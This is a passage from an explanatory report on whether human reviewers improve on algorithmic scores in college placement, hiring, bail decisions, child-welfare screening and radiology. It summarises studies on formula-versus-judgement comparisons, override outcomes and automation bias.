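*College Course Placement Based on Multiple Measures Assessment* (Litschwartz, Cullinan and Hill, 2024) pooled the two trials, which cover 12 colleges and 29,999 students. The old and new systems gave the same placement to 81% of students in mathematics and 68% in English. Students who moved up were about 8 percentage points more likely to pass a college-level course in the subject and earned 2.0 more credits on average. They were also 1.5 percentage points more likely to earn a degree or transfer to a four-year college, but that difference could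 be due to chance.

### Better sorting or a lower bar?

The New York colleges ranked students by a better prediction and also let more of them in. Either change could have produced the gains, so these results don't prove that more information leads to fewer errors.

The added measures reduced error, if an error means misjudging who will pass. Bergman and colleagues compared students whom only the algorithm would have let in with students whom only the test would have let in. In first-term mathematics, the first group passed 61% of the credits they attempted and the second group passed 44%. In English, the figures were 63% and 50%.

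Better sorting should also have helped the students who moved down into remedial courses. The algorithm had given them a lower chance of passing college-level courses than their college would accept, and remedial courses exist for such students. Yet they lost about as much from taking a remedial course as the students who moved up gained from avoiding one. Kopko and colleagues therefore suggest that access to college-level courses, rather than more accurate placement, may explain the gains. Litschwartz and colleagues reach the same view from the pooled data, and note that even students with school averages below 3.0 did better when they skipped the remedial course.

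The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from better sorting and how much from moving more students up. Suppose the New York colleges had moved up only as many students as they moved down. In mathematics, 10% of students would have moved each way. Those moved up gain 8 points and those moved down lose 5, so the overall pass rate rises by 0.3 points. Moving up the remaining 6% adds about 0.5. In English the gain and the loss are both about 7 points, so the swap adds nothing, and the whole gain of about 2.6 points comes from the extra 37% of students who moved up. The estimated totals of 0.8 and 2.6 points are roughly the size of the measured effects, which were 1.2 and 2.1. The 0.3 is well within the margin of error, and the calculation assumes that every student who moved up gained the same amount. Still, it suggests that better sorting explains little of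 the gain.

The Minnesota and Wisconsin results support the same conclusion. Those colleges let students through if they passed either measure. That rule barely improves sorting in the running example, but their students gained at least as much.

Even an accurate prediction of who will pass can be the wrong guide to who needs a remedial course. Imagine one student with an 80% chance of passing college mathematics if she starts now and 75% if she takes the remedial course first, and another whose chances are 40% and 30%. The second student is much more likely to fail, but he also loses more by waiting. Bergman and colleagues used data on students who had been placed by chance to estimate that only 10% of students in mathematics and 6% in English would earn more credits by starting in a remedial course. If those estimates are right, and an error means putting a student in the course that serves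 them worse, nearly every remedial placement was an error, and the most effective correction was to lower the cut-off substantially.

A lower bar also places more students in courses they do not pass. In the first term, the algorithm raised the share of students taking college-level English by 13.5 percentage points and the share passing it by 6.6, so about half of the extra places went to students who did not get a C or better. Those placements are false alarms by the colleges' own standard, even if many of those students would have done no better in a remedial course.

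Neither trial had a third group to show what would have happened if a college had kept the test and lowered its cut-off until it let in as many students as the algorithm did. Pass rates might have fallen, since a test that explains under 1% of the variation in English results is a poor way to choose which students to add. Across all college-level courses, students placed by the algorithm passed 63% of the credits they attempted, compared with 64% for those placed by the test. The extra measures may therefore have helped indirectly, by persuading staff that they could open the courses to many more students without a large rise in the failure rate.

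For English, even that reassurance was weaker than it looked. The algorithm learned only from students who had gone straight into college-level courses, and had to extrapolate to the rest. At one college the two systems between them would have let in nearly everyone, so Bergman and colleagues could check how accurate such extrapolation is. In mathematics, a model fitted only to students whom the test would have let in predicted about as well as one without that restriction. In English, its average squared error was 0.39, compared with 0.23 for the unrestricted model and 0.25 for giving every student a 50% chance. An employer that trains a formula on the people it hired faces the same problem, because it has no record of how rejected applicants would have performed.

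The colleges could also admit more students by moving teachers from remedial classes to college-level ones. An employer with 200 places can't add places this way, so it can expect at most the seven extra qualified people from the job knowledge test.

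## Do people who overrule a score decide better than the score?

Letting recruiters override a score reduces error only if they are right more often than the score in the cases where the two disagree. Psychologists have compared human judgment with scores since at least the 1940s, and most of their results suggest that recruiters are unlikely to do better.

### Formula against judgement

In a 1954 book, the American psychologist Paul Meehl distinguished two ways of combining facts about a person. One is to use a fixed formula, which he called statistical prediction. The other is to weigh the facts in one's head, which he called clinical prediction and admissions offices now call holistic judgement. The distinction does not depend on how the facts were gathered, so a formula can include an interviewer's impression as a mark out of five, and a committee can weigh exam results by intuition.

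In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) restate Meehl's rules for a fair comparison. The expert and the formula should use the same facts, and chance patterns in the cases used to build the formula shouldn't inflate its measured accuracy. By their count, researchers had run nearly 140 comparisons, on subjects ranging from football results to liver disease. Meehl had earlier found hardly half a dozen that favoured the human expert even weakly.

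One comparison comes from parole hearings in Pennsylvania. Interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects, and the parole board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. Within a year, about a quarter of the people it released had failed, for instance by committing a crime or breaking the terms of their parole. The interviewers' ratings were almost unrelated to who failed, with a highest correlation of 0.06. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which is still weak but better than the interviewers achieved with the same information.

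For jobs and education, the main evidence is the 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues, which pools 25 samples from 17 studies. Each study compared a formula's predictions with experts' predictions of the same outcome, based on information as similar as possible. The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and they had at least as much information as the formula, sometimes more. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

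| Outcome | Formula | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula's validity for predicting job performance is more than 50% higher than that of human judgment. In the running example, a screen with a validity of 0.44 would pass about 80 of the 200 qualified applicants, and one with a validity of 0.28 would pass about 64.

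The samples are mostly small and old, some from the 1940s. A formula also predicts better on the data used to set its weights than on new data. Before any correction for this, the formula beat the experts in 24 of the 25 samples. Under the strictest correction, its lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not move ahead in either.

The meta-analysis is evidence for combining several measures by formula, not for a cut-off on a single score. Its formulas typically combined measures such as ability tests, personality questionnaires, interviews and work simulations. A recruiter who weighs several measures badly may still make better selections than a cut-off on one score would produce, if that score is a weak enough predictor.

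Suppose the employer has the software's score and the job knowledge test from the previous section, which has a validity of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.3 with the score. Suppose also that recruiters who weigh the two in their heads lose 36% of the formula's validity, the same share the experts lost when predicting job performance. The table shows how many of the 200 qualified applicants would advance.

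| Validity of the software's score | Score alone | Recruiter weighs both | Formula weighs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88 | 72 | 95 |
| 0.2 | 56 | 62 | 77 |

With a good score, the employer would do better to use the score alone than to let recruiters weigh the test as well, but with a poor score, recruiters who weigh both do better than the score alone. The formula gives the best results in both rows. The 36% is an average over very different measures, so the ranking of the methods matters more than the exact figures.

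### Why judgement loses

Kuncel and colleagues explain the gap with the lens model, which splits a judge's validity into parts:

judge's validity = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is the validity of the best formula. G is how closely the judge's usual weights agree with that formula, and Rₛ is how consistently the judge applies them. C measures insight. It is positive if judges' departures from their usual weights tend to correct the formula's errors.

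A recruiter might have sensible weights (G = 0.9), apply them a little erratically (Rₛ = 0.7) and have no special insight (C = 0). If the best formula has a validity of 0.44, this recruiter's is 0.9 × 0.44 × 0.7, or 0.28. These values of G and Rₛ are invented, but they show that a recruiter need not be very incompetent to produce a gap as large as the one in the meta-analysis.

Researchers have repeatedly found that a formula fitted to an expert's past judgements predicts better than the expert, and the model also accounts for this odd result. In the example, a formula would apply the recruiter's own weights without the inconsistency, so its validity would be 0.9 × 0.44, or 0.40.

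An override is a departure from the formula, so its value depends on C. The recruiter in the example would need a C of about 0.25 to match the best formula. Kuncel and colleagues report that studies usually find values of C at or near zero.

Most of these studies compare a formula with a person working without it. Dawes and colleagues also describe a few in which people saw the formula's answer and could try to improve on it. In one, researchers asked people to pick the winners of a baseball award and told them that a simple rule, choosing the player whose team finished higher, was right 70% of the time. Baseball experts did worse than people who knew less about the game, apparently because they followed the rule less often. Both groups would have done better if they had always followed it. Dawes and colleagues concede that researchers had tried this in only a handful of settings.

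Dawes found that a cut-off based on grades and test scores would have removed 55% of the applicants whom the University of Oregon psychology department's admissions committee turned down, and none whom it accepted. The following year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but he secretly included those below it who seemed to have a particular strength that grades and tests didn't capture. His colleagues never noticed, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. Dawes explains that for each one, there was somebody above the cut-off with a comparable strength and better marks.

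This is good evidence that reading the files below that line would have changed nothing. It doesn't show that the committee chose the right students, because the line was tested by whether it agreed with the committee's decisions.

### Managers who hired against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied overrides at 15 firms hiring for one kind of low-skilled service job. They could not name the job, but compare it to data entry, marking standardised tests or working in a call centre. New workers got several weeks of paid training, and half of those who left did so within 99 days, so the firms badly wanted people who would stay.

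The firms gradually introduced an online test with questions on computer skills, personality, cognitive ability and situations at work. An algorithm turned each applicant's answers into a colour: green for high potential (48% of applicants), yellow for moderate (32%) and red for low (20%). This single score therefore already combined many measures. Hiring managers had the colours as well as the applicants' résumés and their own interviews. The firms encouraged them to use the colours but let them hire whomever they preferred.

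Introducing the test lengthened new workers' tenure by about 25%. The firms' managers were free to ignore the result, so a score can help even when it is only advice.

Hoffman and colleagues then asked whether managers who ignored the score more often hired better people. For each applicant hired, they counted one exception for every unhired applicant in the same pool with a better rating (green is best, then yellow, then red). Suppose ten green and ten yellow applicants compete for five jobs, and the manager hires three greens and two yellows. Seven greens are left over, so each yellow hired counts as seven exceptions, and the total is 14. The maximum possible is 50, if the manager hires five yellows. The exception rate is 14 ÷ 50, or 28%. Dividing by the maximum allows a fair comparison between managers with very different pools of applicants. The average rate across nearly 3,700 pools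 was 22%.

Managers who made more exceptions to the test scores hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about ten percentage points) was associated with job stays about 6% shorter. Locations with higher exception rates also gained less from the test.

A manager might make many exceptions because the green applicants at hand happen to be weak. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month but who got a job there later. If the exceptions had been wise, the people hired first should have stayed longer. Instead, greens passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, a difference that could be chance. Managers also didn't seem to be accepting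 shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity. At the six firms that supplied figures on output per hour, managers who made many exceptions did not hire more productive workers.

The main weakness of the data is that they record hires but not job offers. If every green applicant turns a job down and the manager then hires a yellow, the hire looks like an override. The results held up when Hoffman and colleagues kept only pools with at least as many greens as jobs, which makes it less likely that rejected offers explain the results but doesn't rule it out. Managers also chose how often to overrule the test, and no firm required them to follow it. The study can therefore show that managers who made more exceptions did worse than those who made fewer, but not what a firm would gain by banning exceptions.

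The setting was also unfavourable to human judgement. The workers did one simple task on their own, and the hiring managers generally didn't supervise them afterwards, so the managers had few chances to learn from their hiring mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues expect a manager's private impressions to be more useful in skilled and complex jobs.

### Judges who depart from a risk score

An average can hide a minority who overrule a score well, and there is evidence of such a minority among bail judges. In much of the United States, these judges decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where an algorithm scores the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested for a new crime, and recommends release or detention. Judges there can overrule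 the recommendation.

NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, says that judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one simply because she releases more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 70 out of 100 defendants, the algorithm would release the 70 with the lowest risk scores. Because both release the same number, any difference in misconduct comes from which defendants they choose.

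Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the judges faced similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved. The results depend on that estimate, though they changed little when the researchers made it in several ways.

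On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so how often someone overrules a score is a poor guide to how well they do it. The two groups were also similar in age, politics and experience, although fewer of the good judges had worked in law enforcement. The good judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm didn't have. Angelova and colleagues built a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts available to both judge and algorithm, much as psychologists had done with their experts. The bad judges did worse than the model of themselves, as the older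 research would predict, but the good judges did better than theirs, which means they had a positive C in the lens model.

In a survey, the stronger judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources. The weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more easily swayed by irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

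Requiring all judges to override the score less often might do little to reduce misconduct, and it would also limit the judges whose overrides are good. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but misconduct rates barely changed.

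### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the classic example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and this prediction is right most weeks. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore it. The broken leg is decisive, but broken legs are so rare that the formula's data contain too few examples to give them a weight.

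Broken-leg cases, in which a reviewer knows a decisive fact that the score missed, also occur in screening. A reviewer doesn't need subtle judgement to know that a score is wrong when the transcript shows that the software read an honours grade as a pass, or when a gap in an applicant's record turns out to be due to treatment for a serious illness.

Some of the rare studies in which experts beat a formula follow this pattern. Dawes and colleagues cite one in intensive care, where a doctor who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than APACHE-II, a standard severity score. The doctor had seen things that the score left out. In such cases, they suggest adding the missing facts to the formula, and they note that a later version, APACHE-III, outperformed doctors' judgement at predicting survival. This works for facts that recur often enough to record and test, but a true broken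 leg is too rare for that.

People too often think they have found a broken leg, a decisive fact that the score leaves out. In the running example, suppose that a recruiter advances 50 applicants with average scores in place of the 50 lowest scorers in the group that would have gone on. About 17 of the 50 displaced applicants are qualified. Suppose also that ten of the 50 added applicants have a hidden strength that makes them certain to be qualified, while the other 40 only seem to. Those 40 have the usual 17% chance for an average score, so about seven of them are qualified. The total is again 17, so the recruiter has gained nothing overall despite finding ten strong applicants whom the software missed. In this example, the recruiter breaks even when about one override in five rests on a real broken leg.

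This may explain why experienced recruiters remain confident in their overrides. They remember the ten but can't know how the people they displaced would have performed.

### A child-welfare hotline with a faulty score

A software fault in Pennsylvania provides some of the best evidence that people can catch a score's mistakes. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect to Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the case, which means sending someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing workers a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on public records of welfare, criminal justice and health services.

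*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the child welfare screening tool worked. For each child in a case, one model predicted the chance that the authorities would later remove the child from home, and another predicted the chance of a further call to the hotline. The tool converted each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the worker the highest score any child received. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", but a worker could still close it if a supervisor approved.

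The workers took the tool into account but did not always follow it. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it was introduced, but chose different ones. Among cases whose correct score was high enough for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Even so, they screened in only 66% of the cases for which the tool displayed the label.

Some of those labels were wrong. A fault in the live system made it return zeros for some of the score's inputs, such as parts of a family's history. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what each score should have been and compared the displayed and corrected scores with the workers' decisions up to December 2017.

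The workers' decisions followed the correct score more closely than the displayed score. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. When the correct score was high enough for the mandatory label, they investigated at about the same rate however low the displayed score was, even if the fault had lowered the removal score by more than 12 points. If the county had relied only on a cut-off on the displayed score, it would have closed those cases without looking at them.

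The investigators' later decisions suggest that the workers chose well. In the same 11-to-15 band, more than half of the investigated families with an underestimated score received services, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, an inflated score made little difference to how often they investigated. They screened in 57% of the cases that wrongly carried the mandatory label, not far below the 66% for all labelled cases. Some of these cases would have merited a visit anyway, but the mistakes were also harder to correct, because workers had to persuade a supervisor before dismissing a suspected false alarm and could investigate a suspected missed case without approval.

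The hotline results conflict less with Kuncel and colleagues' than they seem to, because De-Arteaga and colleagues used the tool's own correct score as their standard. They showed that workers could correct for a faulty score, but did not show that workers could decide better than a correct one. The workers had the information they needed to do this, since they heard the call and could look up the family's records in the county's data system, where the facts that the fault had turned into zeros were still correct. They had also learned to read those records before the score was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers who had the score from the start would do as well.

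Overrides can introduce bias as well as correct mistakes, and bias by race or poverty is a particular concern in child welfare. In this period, the share of Black children whose cases workers screened in fell slightly, and the share of white children rose slightly. Among cases whose correct score called for the mandatory label, workers investigated no more often in poor neighbourhoods than in richer ones. These findings are reassuring about who benefited from the workers' discretion, but they cannot show whether the rates for either group were right to begin with.

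### Information that the score lacks

The hotline workers differed from the people in the failed cases because they had relevant information that the score lacked, namely correct records where the tool had zeros. The stronger judges also had useful extra information, about a defendant's drug use or finances. The parole interviewers and the experts in the meta-analysis mostly worked from facts that the formula also had, so their departures from it added noise.

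Research on doctors fits the same condition. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which showing AI predictions to radiologists didn't make them more accurate on average unless they also had contextual information about the patient. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues fits it too, since combining people with AI tended to help where people alone did better than the AI alone. The review appeared in 2024, so its averages describe older systems, and people may now outperform AI less often. The reason for the pattern should still apply, since even a much better model can't use a fact it isn't given.

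A recruiter's extra information, however, has to be relevant enough to justify the weight the recruiter gives it. The hiring managers at the 15 firms had information from interviews that the test didn't capture, yet those who trusted their own view most did worst. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* that a weak source, such as an unstructured interview, can make a holistic judgement less accurate by diluting the better information.

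The further an applicant is below the cut-off, the more relevant a fact must be to justify an override. In the running example, an applicant just below the cut-off has nearly the same 31% chance of being qualified as one just above it, so any fact that slightly favours the lower applicant justifies a swap. An applicant with an average score has a 17% chance. To raise that to 31%, the recruiter needs a fact that is a little over twice as common among qualified applicants with that score as among unqualified ones. For an applicant one standard deviation below average, the fact would have to be about seven times as common. It must also be new information, so a good degree doesn't justify an override if the software has already counted it.

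Employers can use what recruiters notice without letting them overrule the score. Meijer and colleagues describe a compromise in which the recruiter gives each candidate an overall mark, and the formula adds it to the other marks. A candidate with 4 for ability, 5 for conscientiousness, 3 for experience and background, 3 for the interview and 3 for overall impression would get 18. Adding the impression generally doesn't make decisions more accurate, and it doesn't make them less accurate unless it gets a large weight, but it leaves recruiters with some sense of control. It can't handle a true broken leg, though, because a single mark out of five is too small to overturn the rest.

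An employer that allows overrides can test whether they work. *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement*, which concerns medical-school admissions, points out that cases where a formula and a human reader give different results are an opportunity to compare the two. Recruiters could record the fact behind each override, and the employer could later compare the people let through by an override with those who scored just above the cut-off. If the same reason repeatedly proves right, it belongs in the formula. The employer still wouldn't learn how applicants who passed the cut-off but were rejected by recruiters would have done, unless it let a few of them through.

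## When do reviewers follow a score they should question?

A recruiter can't correct a wrong score without first doubting it. The hotline workers in Pennsylvania often doubted wrong scores, but in several experiments people accepted recommendations they could have questioned. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other available information shows it is wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine.

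The definition of automation bias leaves out much ordinary deference. A recruiter who accepts a low score because nothing in the file contradicts it doesn't show automation bias, even if the applicant would have been excellent. She does show it if she rejects an applicant whose file lists a licence that the software failed to find. In both cases, an employer that relies on review to catch the score's mistakes loses a good applicant.

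### Why reviewers stop checking

Seeing the score first can change how a reviewer reads the file. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who is worried by faint spikes at the edge of a lump. The software rates it low risk, so she drops her concern and reports the lump as probably benign, but a biopsy later finds invasive cancer. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first assessment and too little to later evidence.

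Reviewers find a ready-made answer more attractive when they are short of time. In another of Conti and colleagues' examples, the software misses a small tumour and marks nothing on the mammogram. The radiologist, in a busy session, signs it off without looking closely, and the tumour goes undetected.

Some reviewers have nothing to check the score against. If a recruiter sees only a match percentage and a summary written by the same software, a qualification the software overlooked may be missing from both. The hotline workers, by contrast, could open the family's original records.

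Disagreeing with a score also tends to take more work than agreeing, as it did for hotline workers who wanted to close a case that had the mandatory label. Similarly, a recruiter might be able to confirm a rejection with one click but have to write a paragraph to reverse it. If she reverses it and the applicant then does badly, she may also get the blame.

The accuracy of the software matters too, because checking a score that is nearly always right seldom pays. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, puts this into a small model. A reviewer gains 1 from a correct decision and nothing from a wrong one. Checking a case costs her *C* and always reveals the right answer, so it leaves her with 1 − *C*. Accepting the recommendation costs nothing and gives her 1 − *p* on average, where *p* is the probability that it is wrong. She therefore checks only if

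*p* > *C*

Suppose that *C* is 0.1 and that the software is wrong in 15% of cases, with nothing to show which ones. The reviewer checks every case and makes no mistakes. The vendor then improves the software until it is wrong in 5% of cases. Checking is no longer worthwhile for her, so she accepts everything, and the share of wrong decisions rises from zero to 5% even though the software is better.

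The example depends on the reviewer's checks always being right. If they were right only 90% of the time, the employer would want her to accept everything from software that is right 95% of the time. But the model shows that attention can fall without anyone being lazy or foolish, because the reviewer does the work of checking, while a wrong rejection mostly harms the applicant and the employer.

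### Biased recommendations at the University of Washington

Employers often point to human review as a protection against biased software. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The researchers tested whether reviewers would correct recommendations that favoured one race.

Researchers recruited 528 people in the United States online. Each saw a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All four were men with similarly good work histories, and their names and memberships of student and community associations signalled their race. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Participants who did not choose him had to choose two people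 from one racial group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got two.

Each participant did this four times, first without AI and then, in random order, with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The researchers made up the recommendations to control the bias. Neutral recommendations included one candidate from each group, and severely biased ones included both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For the moderate level, the researchers ran résumés through three real language models and copied the rate at which those models favored white candidates. They also tested the same rate in reverse.

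The table shows how often white candidates were the favoured group. Half of the 16 jobs were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: people | Badly paid jobs: AI | Badly paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | even | 49% | even | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
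| Severely favour white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severely favour non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without AI or with neutral recommendations, participants showed no clear preference for either group. With moderate bias, their choices matched the recommendations so closely that the remaining differences could be chance. Only severe bias met any measurable resistance, and even then people favoured the recommended group about 85% to 90% of the time. (Three of the eight comparisons between moderately biased and unbiased conditions were also within the range of chance, so the results for severe bias are firmer.)

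In exploratory comparisons, a low opinion of the software did little to protect participants from its bias. Among those who called the recommendations poor, severe bias towards non-white candidates for well-paid jobs still cut the probability of favouring white candidates by about 45 percentage points. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, choices hardly changed when a severe bias fitted common stereotypes, but shifted by 49 points when it contradicted those stereotypes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues suggest that people resist a bias more easily when they recognise it.

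The experiment provides weaker evidence about automation bias in the strict sense. The four main candidates were about equally good, so nothing in their files showed a recommendation to be wrong, and a participant with no preference could reasonably use it to break the tie. The bias in the recommendations was also hard to see. Software that picked two of the four at random would choose both from the same group one time in three, and each participant saw only three sets of recommendations. People reviewing one vacancy at a time may be unable to detect a bias that shows up only across many vacancies. An employer would have to count the recommendations by group to find it.

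The participants weren't professional recruiters screening for their own employer, and some paid little attention. The researchers discarded 345 of 2,300 scenarios, or 15%, because the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate. They dropped another 429 because of a mistake in how often the software recommended each group, which left 1,526. Real software may also score candidates instead of recommending some and not others, and a recruiter may find a score of 68 easier to overrule than a "no".

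### Recruiters with better and worse software

Dell'Acqua tested his model on 181 professional recruiters. Each assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' mathematical skills, so he knew which decisions were right. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

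He randomly assigned them to software that was always right, right about 85% of the time, or right about 75% of the time, or to no software. He told them how accurate their software was. They assessed four applications alone and eight with the software, learning after each whether they had been right. The remaining 32 counted towards the results.

As the model predicts, recruiters with the 85% software followed it more often than those with the 75% software, and they spent less time on each application. They were also slightly less accurate. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, works out the approximate figures from Dell'Acqua's regressions:

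| Software | Accuracy of the software alone | Accuracy of recruiters using it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Worse | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better | 85% | 74.4% |

The one-point gap between the last two groups of recruiters could be due to chance. It was statistically significant only on a measure that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence in each decision.

Collins points to a much larger gap, between the 74.4% of cases that recruiters with the better software got right and the 85% they would have got right by following it. To fall that far short, they must have overruled it in more than a tenth of cases and been wrong in most of those. Dell'Acqua attributes their poorer results to following the software too much, but on these figures they would have gained far more by always following it. Even with perfect software, some recruiters overruled it, and the more experienced ones did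 worse with it than the less experienced.

Better software did reduce recruiters' attention in this experiment, but their attention helped little because they were poor at judging mathematical ability from a CV. Giving them worse software to keep them attentive would be a bad remedy here, since it gains one point at best, while removing them from the decision gains more than ten.

Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* made the study widely known. In the passage Collins quotes, Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. He is wrong about the comparison with no AI, since Dell'Acqua found that recruiters did better with either kind of imperfect software than without it. Collins also doubts that the main result would replicate. The instructions described the better software as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes and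 the worse as performing "well" with "some" mistakes, so the recruiters may have been responding to this wording.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Medical experiments come closer to the strict definition of automation bias, because the image contains the evidence against a wrong suggestion. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale, which runs from clearly normal to highly suspicious. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had chosen these ratings themselves. They made the first ten correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

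| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. The fall in accuracy overstates the harm of a wrong suggestion compared with no suggestion, because right suggestions probably improved the figures in the first column. The share of wrong suggestions was also high, at 30%. Fewer wrong suggestions would do less damage overall, though by Dell'Acqua's logic radiologists might follow each one more readily.

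A reviewer's wrong rating also isn't always copied from the software. In a later simulation with radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the researchers counted automation bias only when a resident's answer matched the software's specific mistake. That is a fairer measure, although a resident could still have made the same mistake unaided.

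Later work suggests that experienced readers may resist some errors altogether. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without an AI that raised some false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the false-alarm cases as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so the unchanged figure is weak evidence that very experienced readers resist these errors.

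*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an AI assistant in pathology that improved readers' results overall but led them into mistakes on hard cases when its suggestion was wrong. An organisation that looked only at average accuracy might not notice that review had stopped working on the cases that most needed it.

### How much control recruiters think they have

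Few reviewers would say they merely confirm the software's recommendations. For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 people who recruit staff in the United States between September and December 2025. All had used generative AI in hiring, and most insisted that they made the decisions themselves.

Recruiters' accounts of their work often suggested that they relied on screening tools without checking the results closely. One recruiter used an AI agent that approved about 15% of applicants, and said she could "almost blindly" move those applicants on to an interview. She still felt in control, because she was responsible for the result and the agent did what she told it to. Another called her office's screening tool a filter that saved her time, and said she didn't necessarily double-check the applicants it removed.

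The second habit is riskier for applicants. An interviewer may notice when the agent has wrongly approved someone, but an applicant whom the filter wrongly removes may never reach a person, so the recruiter doesn't see the mistakes that would make her trust the tool less.

AI also influenced decisions before anyone compared candidates. One director of recruitment said his team did not use AI for real hiring decisions, but the team had Gemini transcribe conversations with hiring managers and turn them into interview questions and marking guides, which needed little further work. Another recruiter passed AI summaries of interviews to hiring managers, who very rarely checked the transcript. A manager who reads only the summary can disagree with its conclusion but cannot tell whether it left out a good answer.

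Some recruiters had little choice about using these tools. Several said that their companies had targets for using more AI, or that they received more AI-written applications than they could read unaided. Surati and colleagues also found signs that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing the skills needed to question the software. One interviewee doubted that people new to the job took as many notes as their predecessors had.

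Independent judgement did not always look like an improvement either. Recruiters who no longer trusted polished résumés said they relied on gut instinct and on whether someone would fit the company's culture. Research on holistic judgement gives little reason to expect this approach to work better.

These are recruiters' own descriptions, and nobody checked them against their decisions. The sample is also small and unusual. Surati and colleagues sent 560 LinkedIn messages to find 19 of their 22 interviewees. The interviews are good evidence that a recruiter can sincerely feel in control while checking very little, but not of how common this is.

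### The Cigna claims

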